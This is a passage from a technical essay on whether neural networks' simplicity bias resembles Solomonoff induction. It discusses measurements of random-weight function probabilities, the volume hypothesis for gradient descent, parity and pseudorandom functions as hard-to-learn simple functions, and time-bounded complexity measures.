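The proxy also introduces errors. The distribution of random weights is symmetric across the seven inputs, so copying the seventh input and copying the sixth must be exactly equally probable. Yet the formula gives the table for copying the seventh input a score of 21 and the table for copying the sixth a score of 28. If each bit halved the probability, that difference would amount to a factor of 128. Errors of this size hardly affect a trend over dozens of bits, but they matter a lot when comparing two functions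 of similar length.

### Bias against the number of functions

Even when each simple function is much more probable than each complex one, complex functions may be more probable as a group because there are so many of them. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions.

Suppose P(f) is proportional to 2^-K(f). The total probability of all the functions with complexity K is then proportional to

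2^K × 2^-K = 1

which is the same for every K. The bias exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions. With 128 levels of complexity, each level gets about 1/128 of the probability, and a random draw has only about 30 chances in 128 of producing a function with a complexity below 30. So even a network with exactly this bias doesn't usually compute a very simple function before training.

Now suppose the bias is slightly weaker, and P(f) is proportional to 2^(−0.8K(f)). The total for each level is then proportional to 2^(0.2K). Over a range of 100 bits, a single simple function is still favoured over a single complex one by 2^80, or about 10^24. But the complex functions as a group are favoured by 2^20, or about a million. (The slope here is measured on a scale where about 2^K functions have complexity K, so it isn't directly comparable with the constant a in the bound, which depends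 on the units of the score.)

We can also estimate how this bias affects learning. Suppose we draw weights at random until the network agrees with a target function on 64 of the 128 rows. A function unrelated to the target agrees on all 64 with a probability of about 2^-64, so the unrelated functions together keep about 2^-64 of the total probability, while the target keeps all of its own. With a slope of 1, a target of complexity K starts with a probability of about 2^-(K+7), so it outweighs the unrelated functions if K is below about 57. With a slope of 0.8, the limit drops to about 44. With a slope of 0.5, even the simplest target starts with less than 2^-64, so the resulting network will almost always compute a different function. This estimate ignores functions that nearly match the target, but it shows why learning depends so much on the strength of the bias.

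### Varying the bias

The early experiments showed that networks have a simplicity bias and that they generalise, but nobody could change the bias much, so some other property of networks might have explained the generalisation. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2023 study, describes a way to change the bias.

They used networks with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units. Instead of ReLU, each unit applied tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. They drew the weights from a bell curve centred on zero and varied its standard deviation, which I'll call the weight spread, from 1 to 8. They made 10^8 draws for each setting.

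When the weight spread is large, a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until the outputs are unrelated. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. Mingard and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which the width, depth and weight spread all go to infinity. The outputs for the 128 inputs then behave like independent coin tosses, so every table has probability 2^-128 and there is no simplicity bias. ReLU networks don't respond to the spread in this way. If we ignore the constants added at each layer, doubling all the weights only multiplies the output by a positive number, which leaves the table unchanged.

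At a spread of 1, the total probability at each level of complexity was nearly flat, as in the calculation with a slope of 1. ReLU networks gave similar results. At a spread of 8, the total was much higher for complex functions. Yet the network with a spread of 8 also has a strong simplicity bias by most people's standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. That is about 2^83, or a slope of roughly two-thirds on the idealised scale above. Over 100 bits, such a slope would favour complex functions as a group by a factor of about ten billion.

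Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 rows until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. The network with a spread of 1 generalised much better on simple targets. It typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the network with a spread of 8 typically learned one more complex than the target. Both networks did poorly on very complex targets.

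Mingard and colleagues also limited complexity directly, by training on 100 rows and discarding every function whose complexity was above a cutoff. With the cutoff below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training rows. Errors on the remaining rows were lowest when the cutoff equalled the target's complexity. As the cutoff rose further, a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training rows made steadily more errors. The errors of the network with a spread of 1 hardly changed, because it rarely chose the complex functions that the higher cutoff allowed. In 10,000 samples this network found no solution with a complexity above about 70, and the network with a spread of 8 found none below about 70.

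This is good evidence that the strength of the simplicity bias affects how well these networks generalise. It isn't conclusive alone, because the weight spread also determines where gradient descent starts and so could affect training in other ways. Mingard and colleagues address this by comparing trained networks with random sampling, and find a close match.

### How far the measurements reach

All direct measurements of P(f) come from functions with very few inputs. Even with seven inputs, 10^8 draws reveal only the most probable functions. Each further input doubles the length of the truth table and squares the number of functions.

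The evidence for larger problems is less direct, because the systems were too big for Mingard and colleagues to repeat the full calculation. They instead trained tanh networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Errors on new images rose with the weight spread and the number of layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. On 1,000 MNIST images, raising the spread from 1 to 2 made complex labellings much more probable in random networks. When they replaced a quarter or half of the training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the more strongly biased networks lost much of their advantage. These results fit the pattern from the small networks.

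The proxies are also harder to check at this scale. On small tables, Lempel-Ziv complexity correlates with several other measures, including sensitivity (how readily the output changes when one input changes). Earlier researchers had found similar agreement for transformers and LSTMs on small logical functions. In their 2023 version, Mingard and colleagues knew of no such comparison for image datasets like MNIST. The Lempel-Ziv score also depends on the order of the rows in the table. Counting order is a natural choice for seven binary inputs, but photographs and sentences have no such order.

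The tanh results show that the choice of operation and the weight spread can weaken or remove the bias, so it isn't a general property of neural networks. Mingard and colleagues point out that people don't normally train networks in the chaotic regime, so this may matter little in practice. They couldn't make the bias much stronger than the 2^-K trend, and they note that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to learn.

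It's unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds to the simplicity bias of random weights. If they're right, measurements of random networks leave out much of what determines how such a model turns out, even if every result here also holds for networks that large.

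### Sterkenburg's objection

Sterkenburg accepts that these findings are interesting and possibly significant. Under certain conditions, certain networks have a prior that resembles that of a popular compression algorithm, and this prior suits real data. But Sterkenburg doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat this prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. In Sterkenburg's view, identifying a network's bias only begins an explanation, and the next task is to find out which kinds of data the bias suits.

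A defender could reply that the connection isn't arbitrary, because researchers used existing measures rather than searching for a compressor that matched the network after the fact. Several of these measures gave similar results, and the bound of Dingle and colleagues involves Kolmogorov complexity, K, itself before any proxy replaces it.

I think this reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that "simple" isn't just another name for "probable" in these experiments. But a network with no bias at all would also satisfy the bound, so the bound alone can't establish a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior. The bound is also the wrong half of the coding theorem for this purpose, because it sets only a maximum probability for each function, while Solomonoff's regret guarantee rests on the minimum weight that each program gets. A network could give a function of complexity 20 a probability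 of 2^-60 without violating the bound, but its guarantee for that function would be 40 bits weaker than Solomonoff's.

Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that much more work was needed to tell whether the links to Solomonoff induction were "superficial or profound". They noted that networks are computable and so can't reproduce the universal prior, and they claimed only a "qualitative similarity" in that both methods allow every hypothesis in principle and give exponentially more weight to simple ones. In the main text of the 2025 version, they call the formal arguments for Solomonoff induction an interesting direction to explore. They keep the remark about a qualitative similarity, which Sterkenburg quotes, in the supplement.

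Ard Louis, who worked on all these network studies, discusses the philosophical side in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025). That paper came out a year before Sterkenburg's survey and answers a different philosopher, Daniel Herrmann, so it isn't a reply to the objection. Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede that simplicity alone doesn't make a hypothesis more credible, and they cite earlier work by Sterkenburg and Neth as casting doubt on attempts to justify Occam's razor through Solomonoff induction. They also warn philosophers about "decorative prose", the speculative remarks that scientists add to technical papers to suggest a wider importance. Sterkenburg borrows the phrase and wonders whether the remarks about Solomonoff induction in the network study are an example.

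Keinath-Esmail and Louis still describe networks as biased toward "(Kolmogorov) simple" functions, and they attribute modern AI's success to this bias. For them, the main open question is why the data we care about are so simple. Sterkenburg asks which data the bias suits, and the results from small networks give part of the answer. The bias mostly suits functions whose tables compress well, but it doesn't suit all of them. In 10^8 random draws, no network computed whether two of its inputs were equal.

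## Whether gradient descent finds the same functions as random sampling

The measurements of P(f) describe networks before training. They tell us about trained networks only if gradient descent chooses among the functions that fit the data in roughly the way that random drawing would. Suppose we drew weights at random, threw away every draw that made an error on the training set S, and kept the rest. A function f that fits S would then turn up with probability

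P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit S. Dividing by P(S) doesn't change the ratios between functions. If one function was a thousand times as probable as another before training, and both fit the data, it is still a thousand times as probable afterwards.

Now let P_SGD(f|S) be the probability that training from a random starting point ends at f. The hypothesis is that

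P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P(f) / P(S)

for every f that fits S. In other words, training lands on a function roughly in proportion to the volume of weights that compute it, with volume measured by the distribution of starting weights.

Researchers call this the volume hypothesis, but some use the name for a weaker claim. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026) take it to mean that a large share of the weights that fit the training data also do well on new data. That could be true even if gradient descent and random sampling favoured different functions, since two learners can both score 90% and make different mistakes. An argument about which system training produces needs the stronger claim that both methods favour the same functions.

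### Estimating both probabilities

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two probabilities function by function. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They defined a function by its answers on 100 test images, so there were 2^100 (about 10^30) possible functions.

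To estimate P_SGD(f|S), they trained the network a million times from fresh random weights, stopped each run after the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors, and counted how often each string of 100 answers appeared. To estimate P(f|S), they used a result about very wide networks, because randomly drawn weights would practically never label 10,000 images correctly. As the layers get wider, the outputs of a random network on any set of images approach a joint bell-curve distribution, called a Gaussian process. A standard formula then gives the distribution of the test outputs given the training outputs. They drew a million sets of test outputs from this distribution and converted each output to "odd" or "even".

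The two estimates agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and the two probabilities of a given function usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the probability for trained networks and 99.96% for random sampling. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between the two estimates for image networks on photographs of clothing, for an LSTM on film reviews, and for variants of SGD such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images brought the estimates closer together.

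Both methods got about 98 of the 100 test images right, so the common functions were all the correct labelling with a few changes. Errors on different images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of separate error rates for each image. Two methods would therefore agree fairly well as long as they tended to misclassify the same few digits. This makes agreement to within a factor of ten less impressive than the average function's probability of 10^-30 would suggest. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the methods agree on unfamiliar kinds of input, where systems with different goals might behave differently.

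Training and random sampling matched much less closely when 20% of the training images had random labels. The functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the probability for random sampling, but only 24.3% for trained networks. Training usually ended at functions that random sampling rarely or never produced. The average error was 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for random sampling.

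Mingard and colleagues offer an informal explanation. Each function has a volume of weights that compute it and a "basin of attraction", the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If one function's volume is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, its basin will probably be larger too, whatever the details of the optimiser. Random labels weaken the bias among the functions that fit, so those details start to matter. If this is right, volume is a good guide only to large differences in probability. If each bit of program length halves the probability, a factor of ten is a little over three bits, so a difference of two or three bits between candidate functions could disappear even where gradient descent and random sampling match well.

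The later study of networks with seven binary inputs tests the hypothesis differently. Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the learned function would be, using the formula

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

Here P(K) is the probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K, m is the number of training rows, and ε(K) is the share of rows on which a function of that complexity disagrees with the target. The last factor is averaged over the five functions closest to the target at each complexity. By this formula, a function that is wrong on one row in eight has about one chance in 5,000 of fitting 64 training rows. For both the strongly biased network and the weakly biased one, the predictions captured the main trends in 1,000 training runs for each of several targets and training-set sizes. But this comparison groups functions by complexity, so it would come out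 the same even if training and random sampling favored different functions of equal complexity.

### Guess and check

On very small training sets, researchers can draw random weights until some fit the data. Chiang and colleagues did this in 2023 and called the procedure "guess and check". They reported that the guessed networks generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD, and concluded that architecture matters most and SGD's own bias is secondary.

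Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this result to poor starting weights. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, while guess and check averaged 82.8%. With smaller, standard starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and check didn't improve because, as noted earlier, the answers of ReLU networks don't depend on the scale of the weights.

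The starting weights matter for SGD because it reduces an error measure called cross-entropy loss. This loss keeps falling after every answer is right, as the network's outputs grow more confident. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network fits the data, and training nearly stops. With smaller weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary between the classes away from the training images. Peleg and Hein confirmed this by starting SGD from networks found by random guessing that already fit the data perfectly. Further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them.

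Stopping training early doesn't restore the match, though. After a single pass through the data, SGD's networks had roughly the same range of losses as the guessed ones, once corrected for the scale of the outputs, but were more accurate at the same loss. In the experiment with 10,000 digits, Adagrad, another variant of SGD, still agreed well with random sampling after 64 extra passes. The size of the training set may explain more of the disagreement than the stopping rule does.

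Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the network. Wider networks were more accurate with SGD, but guess and check mostly stayed at the same accuracy and needed about as many guesses to find a fit, so the improvement must come from SGD. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate, and SGD either got worse too or stayed level, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. These experiments only covered two-class problems with at most 32 training images, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images.

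### Counting the weights that fit

Pakman and colleagues study larger training sets by estimating how many settings of the weights fit the data, without finding those settings by guessing. Ebtekar and colleagues cite this study and the experiment by Chiang and colleagues as evidence that random search generalises well. Every weight in Pakman and colleagues' networks is either 1 or −1, so a volume of weights is measured by counting settings. The smallest network has 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 possible settings.

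The counting method comes from statistical physics. A computer takes a random walk through the settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a score for each combination of training and test accuracy. Each visit to a combination raises its score, which makes the walk less likely to return. Once the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, the scores show how many settings each combination contains. Among the settings that fit all the training data, the count falls off steeply on either side of one test accuracy, so a randomly sampled setting would almost certainly have a test accuracy near that value. Some of these walks took more than three weeks.

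For the smallest network on the ten MNIST digits, where blind guessing would score 10%, Pakman and colleagues report these accuracies on new images:

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent on all the data at once | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

They conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks with more training data, and that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and found that in many cases typical low-loss weights generalised as well as or better than weights from carefully tuned SGD, though the effect vanished for wide networks in one of their examples.

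The trend is less clear than this suggests. Across three architectures and two image collections, the gap shrank in every case between 30 and 300 images, but between 300 and 600, the gap between SGD and random sampling grew in three of the six cases. Gaps in accuracy also tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%. In the table, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Against SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Random sampling does far better than chance, but these results don't establish that it would catch up with gradient descent given more data. The comparison might also differ in ordinary networks, because networks restricted to two weight values need a special training method.

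A theorem helps explain why randomly drawn weights generalise at all. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network with D layers of W units, whose weights are drawn evenly from all those that fit n training examples. They assume that a much smaller network, with d layers of w units, also matches the true function closely. The large network can imitate the small one by using w units in each layer and ignoring the others. This fixes roughly w × W × D weights to within some tolerance and leaves most of the others free, so the settings that imitate the small network fill a comparatively large volume. The probability of error on a new input is then, with high probability, at most about

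w × d × W × D / n

if we ignore constants and logarithms. For a small network with three layers of 10 units inside a large one with ten layers of 1,000, the product on top is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million weights.

Madhow and Wang chose random sampling because it adds no bias toward simplicity beyond the architecture's own, and their theorem doesn't cover how close gradient descent comes to it. They also measure simplicity by network size rather than program length. If a fixed share of the training labels is wrong, their bound becomes roughly that share times W, the number of units in a layer. For a layer of 1,000 units, the bound is useless unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

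### Why gradient descent isn't a fair sampler

Under some conditions, SGD would sample in proportion to volume. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* and similar work sample by guess and check instead of SGD, but *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) considers SGD itself. SGD's steps are noisy because each batch of examples is random. If the noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, SGD would follow the same equation as a method physicists use for random sampling. At the right noise level, its long-run distribution would weight each parameter setting by its starting probability and by how well it fits the data.

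In practice the noise is stronger in directions where the loss rises steeply, as Scherlis and Belrose (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They add that even a method designed to sample correctly would take unrealistically long to reach its long-run distribution. They also work through the simplest case, a bowl-shaped loss with no noise, where gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by e^(−ht) after time t, with h the curvature in that direction. If one direction has curvature 1 and another has curvature 0.01, then after 100 units of time the spread of the weights has shrunk to e^(−100) of its initial value in the steep direction, but only to e^(−1) in the shallow one. A correct sampler would leave at most ten times as much spread in the shallow direction as in the steep one.

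Scherlis and Belrose therefore think the strong form of the hypothesis is probably false for real networks. They prefer a version about whole basins, in which the probability of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the volume of its neighbourhood, even if training does not sample points uniformly within it. On this view, the proportionality comes from the random starting point.

The optimiser's settings also affect the result. In the odd-and-even experiment with Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size for the larger batches reduced their error to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches lowered the error instead. Mingard and colleagues regard such differences as second-order, which is reasonable for their question of why networks generalise at all. The differences matter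 more for predicting which of two functions that both fit the data a given training run will produce.

Scherlis and Belrose conjecture that optimisers like Adam often generalise worse than plain SGD because they partly undo the uneven map from weights to functions, and with it the advantage of simple functions. The function-by-function comparison gives this little support, since Adam's results still correlated well with random sampling. Peleg and Hein deliberately left out learning-rate schedules and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, so their experiments don't show how much bias these common techniques add.

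### Measuring the volume around a trained network

For a large network, no one can count how often random weights compute a given function, but one can try to measure the region around a single trained network. Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights and move in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. They usually use an average KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, of 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). They repeat this in many directions and calculate the region's volume from the distances. To turn the volume into a probability, they weight each point by how likely the random starting distribution is to produce it.

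For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that the chance of randomly drawing weights in this region is about one in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits for each of the model's roughly 31 million weights. Storing each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number would take less space, so the estimate is a very loose measure of the model's complexity.

The main source of error is that volume in n dimensions depends on the nth power of distance. With millions of dimensions, a few unusually long directions can contain nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them, so plain sampling typically gives an answer millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improve on it by sampling flat directions more often, using information the Adam optimiser already records about each weight. The method is correct on average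 and seldom overshoots by much, so they can treat a larger estimate as more accurate, but they still don't know how far their estimates are from the true volume. They also measure only the part of a region that straight lines from the trained weights can reach, and other regions may contain networks with nearly the same behaviour.

Comparisons of estimated volume between networks may be more reliable than the absolute estimates. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network normally and another with an added penalty that made it do badly on a set of held-out images. Both fitted the training data. The penalised network had the larger estimated volume for much of training, but the order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images began to diverge, and it ended with the smaller volume. This fits the volume hypothesis, but it doesn't test whether gradient descent selects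 networks by volume. Testing that would require estimating the volume of starting weights that lead to each outcome, which Scherlis and Belrose propose as future work.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volume of weight space around solutions with different amounts of training data. They found small regions that generalised well but that training was unlikely to reach. With more data, these regions became larger relative to those around other solutions. So the volume around a solution depends on the amount of training data as well as the function it computes, and a function that training almost never finds on a small dataset might become a likely outcome on a larger one.

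### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The function-by-function comparisons all use small classifiers trained until they make no training errors. A language model never perfectly predicts the huge body of text it is pretrained on, so P(f)/P(S) must be replaced by a formula that weights every parameter setting by how well it predicts the data. Nobody has compared that formula with the results of gradient descent for a large language model. The figure for Pythia 31M is the volume around one trained model and doesn't measure how often training produces similar models.

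Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a narrower task, so the relevant prior is the probability that random weights near the pretrained model compute f, rather than the probability that a completely random network does. The two priors could favour very different functions. *Neural Thickets* (2026) finds that networks good at particular tasks are common near the pretrained weights. Its method makes random changes to those weights and keeps the networks that score best, which is guess and check from a much better starting point. Its success suggests that volume may be informative in fine-tuning too, but volume near the pretrained weights reflects what the model learned in pretraining, and it might favour a function that would take a long program to write from scratch.

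Gradient descent is also harder to compare with random sampling in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. The training data depend on what the system does, and a system that never tries an action never gets a reward or penalty for it. Two runs from different starting weights can therefore learn from different data, so there is no single training set S for random sampling to fit.

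## Where Kolmogorov complexity and ease of learning come apart

Some functions have very short programs but are hard for networks to learn. They help distinguish two interpretations of the results on small tables. Networks might favour short programs as such, or some other property that simple functions usually share.

### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A one-line program can compute it by adding up the bits and taking the remainder after dividing by 2. On four inputs, its truth table is 0110100110010110. The table for five inputs is this one followed by a copy with every bit flipped. Repeating that step forever produces the Thue-Morse sequence, so a very short program can also print parity's table for any number of inputs.

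However, flipping any single input always flips the output. Someone who knows six of the seven inputs still has to guess.

A variant called sparse parity shows how this affects gradient descent. Suppose the label is the parity of three out of 50 inputs, and the learner has to find the right three among 19,600 possible triples. Say the true triple is inputs 1, 2 and 3, and the learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. The guess gives the right label exactly when inputs 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time. A guess with no correct inputs is also right half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that accuracy therefore doesn't show which guessed inputs are right until all of them are. A gradient is an average over examples, and on this problem nearly all the averages that could guide the search are zero or very small.

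The statistical-query model turns this into a theorem. A learner in this model never looks at single examples. It asks for the average of some quantity over the data and gets an answer with a fixed amount of noise, much as gradient descent does. To find k relevant inputs among n, it needs

number of queries = Ω(n^k)

where Ω means "at least some constant times". With 30 inputs of which four matter, n^k is 810,000. Yet there are only 27,405 possible sets of four, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 15 or 20 examples contain enough information to settle the matter. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, also finds the answer quickly if the labels contain no errors. The data and the function are both simple, and the trouble lies in learning from noisy averages.

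Networks can still learn small sparse parities. Barak and colleagues tried 15 network configurations on problems with n = 10, 20 or 30 inputs, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 mattered. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The error typically stayed near chance for most of training and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that the gradients for the relevant inputs differ slightly from the others at the start, and that training gradually amplifies the difference. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but no network did in a million runs. The number of steps needed grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, and the growth was steeper on larger problems.

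Two rules can have nearly the same program length and still differ greatly in how easily a network learns them. "All of these three inputs are 1" takes about as many bits to specify as "an odd number of these three inputs are 1", because the two programs differ by about a word. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) trained small transformers on both kinds of rule. The networks learned the "all" rule efficiently. They also learned the "odd number" rule, called sparse parity, on short inputs, but with 64 or more inputs at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length. A defender of the program-length view might reply that the training time for sparse parity matches a prior that halves with each bit, since naming k inputs out of n takes about k log₂ n bits and 2 to that power is n^k. But the "all" rule takes just as many bits to name its inputs, so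 this doesn't explain why it is easier to learn.

The contrast is starker when the function depends on every bit of the input. Altabaa and colleagues found that their transformers learned majority, which outputs 1 if more than half the bits are 1. Some trained on strings of at most 32 bits still got it right on strings of 256. When trained on 65,536 examples of the parity of eight bits, the networks reached only 49.7% to 59.1% accuracy on those same examples. There are only 256 different eight-bit strings, so the networks failed to fit a short table that the training data repeated many times.

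### Sensitivity and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs. This average is n for parity of n bits, grows only as the square root of n for majority, and is 1 at any length for a rule that copies the first bit.

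Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that if a function's average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, any transformer computing it occupies an isolated point in weight space. On long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights makes the network compute a different function, usually a much less sensitive one. The weights that compute such a function therefore fill very little volume, so random draws rarely hit them. In experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, networks trained on parity became steadily more fragile as the inputs got longer, while those trained on the other functions hardly did.

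Hahn and Rofin set out the theorem's limits. It concerns very long inputs and the shape of the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it. It also covers transformers in which every position can read every other, unlike the usual language model. Transformers can still learn parity on short inputs. Hahn and Rofin report 39 runs that learned it on 25 bits, so the failure at eight bits must be partly due to the design and training of those particular networks.

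Ease of learning also depends heavily on the architecture. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, learn parity easily and extend it to longer inputs. Parity has the same Kolmogorov complexity whichever network is learning it, so its complexity can't explain why some networks learn it more easily than others. *Neural Networks are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) makes a related point about the upper bound on P(f) from the simplicity-bias research, with which it shares some researchers. The bound depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may miss variations that come from the architecture.

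### Writing out the intermediate steps

A recurrent network can keep a running parity and update it with each new bit. A transformer can do the same if it writes its working down. Let t_i be the parity of the first i bits. Then

t_i = x_i XOR t_(i−1)

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1. Each step depends on just two bits, however long the input is. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to produce these running parities, its solutions were no longer fragile, even on inputs of around 300 bits.

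The same pattern appears in large language models. Altabaa and colleagues tested five of them with reasoning switched off, and none solved parity on 128 bits. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that length, and they don't list parity among the exceptions.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that a transformer can represent parity in a single pass, since researchers have constructed weights that do so. But training has great trouble finding those weights.

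The step-by-step version is almost the same short program, so program length can't explain the improvement. Part of the improvement comes from the data, because each example in Hahn and Rofin's experiment included the correct running parities. A learner trained only on final answers has to discover the useful intermediate steps.

Ebtekar and colleagues see this kind of reasoning as a sign that leading models are moving toward universal computation, and so toward something like Solomonoff induction. A transformer can run any program if it writes out enough steps, but that doesn't necessarily make it good at finding the shortest program that fits its data.

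### Functions that look like noise

Gradient descent has difficulty learning parity, but Gaussian elimination learns it easily. Cryptography provides functions that no efficient method can learn, if a widely held assumption is true.

The starting point is a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random key into a longer string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition. Let G be the generator, k the length of the key s, and u a truly random string as long as G's output. G is pseudorandom if every test D that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of k) satisfies

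|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| < negl(k)

where negl(k) shrinks faster than one over any power of k. In other words, no efficient test can tell the output from noise with more than a negligible advantage.

A construction by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali turns such a generator into a pseudorandom function. If the generator doubles the length of the key, the function runs it on the key and keeps the left or right half of the result, depending on the first input bit. That half becomes the key for the next round, which uses the next input bit. After one round for each input bit, the function outputs the last bit of the final key.

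With a 128-bit key and 64 inputs, the truth table has 2^64 rows, but the program needs only the generator's code and the key, perhaps a few thousand bits. Suppose an efficient learner could study a modest number of rows and then predict new ones noticeably better than chance. No learner can do this on a truly random table, so we could use the learner to tell the pseudorandom table from a random one. By definition, no efficient test can do that, so no efficient learner can succeed, whether it uses gradient descent or another method.

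After thousands of rows, Solomonoff induction would predict nearly all the rest, because its total loss on the table is at most about the length of the program. A network of moderate size could also compute the function if someone set its weights by hand, but efficient training can't find this simple function from examples.

All this depends on the assumption that pseudorandom generators exist. Nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which remains an open problem. The assumption only requires that no polynomial-time test can tell a generator's output from random bits. An algorithm that solved a hard logic problem such as 3-SAT in less than exponential time would not be enough to refute it, because that could still be far more than polynomial time.

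Such an algorithm could undermine stronger assumptions, which say that breaking a generator takes exponential time. Whether any key fits the observed output can be written as a 3-SAT problem about as large as the generator's circuit. If the circuit's size grew only in proportion to the key's length, the algorithm would solve this problem in time subexponential in that length. If the circuit grew faster, the algorithm might be no faster than trying every key.

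The example refutes the general claim that any function computed by a short program is learnable. It has no direct bearing on ordinary language modelling, because nobody trains a network mainly on pseudorandom tables, and hashes and random-looking access keys make up only a small part of the training text.

### Charging for running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, while one pass through a network performs a fixed number of operations. For example, a short program can follow a long list of instructions for shuffling five cups and work out where each cup ends up. Altabaa and colleagues note that, on a standard conjecture about circuits, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for lists of every length, even though a short program can.

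Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for time:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that output x of (|p| + log₂ t(p))

where t(p) is the number of steps p takes. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. A 100-bit program that runs for about a million steps scores 120, the same as a 110-bit program that runs for about a thousand.

Speed priors build this idea into prediction by giving slow programs less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original one. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) introduces a version based on Kt and proves that, for data from any source computable in polynomial time, its loss bounds are only a logarithmic factor worse than Solomonoff's. If the source is deterministic, the predictor makes only a logarithmic number of errors.

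Kt's penalty for running time helps with the cups but not with parity, which is quick to compute. Printing parity's table for seven inputs takes perhaps a thousand steps, which adds about ten bits to Kt. Pseudorandom functions are also quick to compute given the key. Finding the program is the slow part. A parallel search that favours shorter programs needs about 2^Kt steps, so a 128-bit key alone makes the search infeasible, even though it adds only 128 bits to Kt.

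Finzi and colleagues take a different approach and ask what a learner with limited time can get out of the data. Consider every probabilistic model P that runs within a time budget, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ (1/P(x))

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model. When the sum of the two is minimized, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the data's epiplexity and the second its time-bounded entropy. Roughly, epiplexity is the structure that the learner can absorb, and time-bounded entropy is what looks like noise to it. They estimate epiplexity from the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss.

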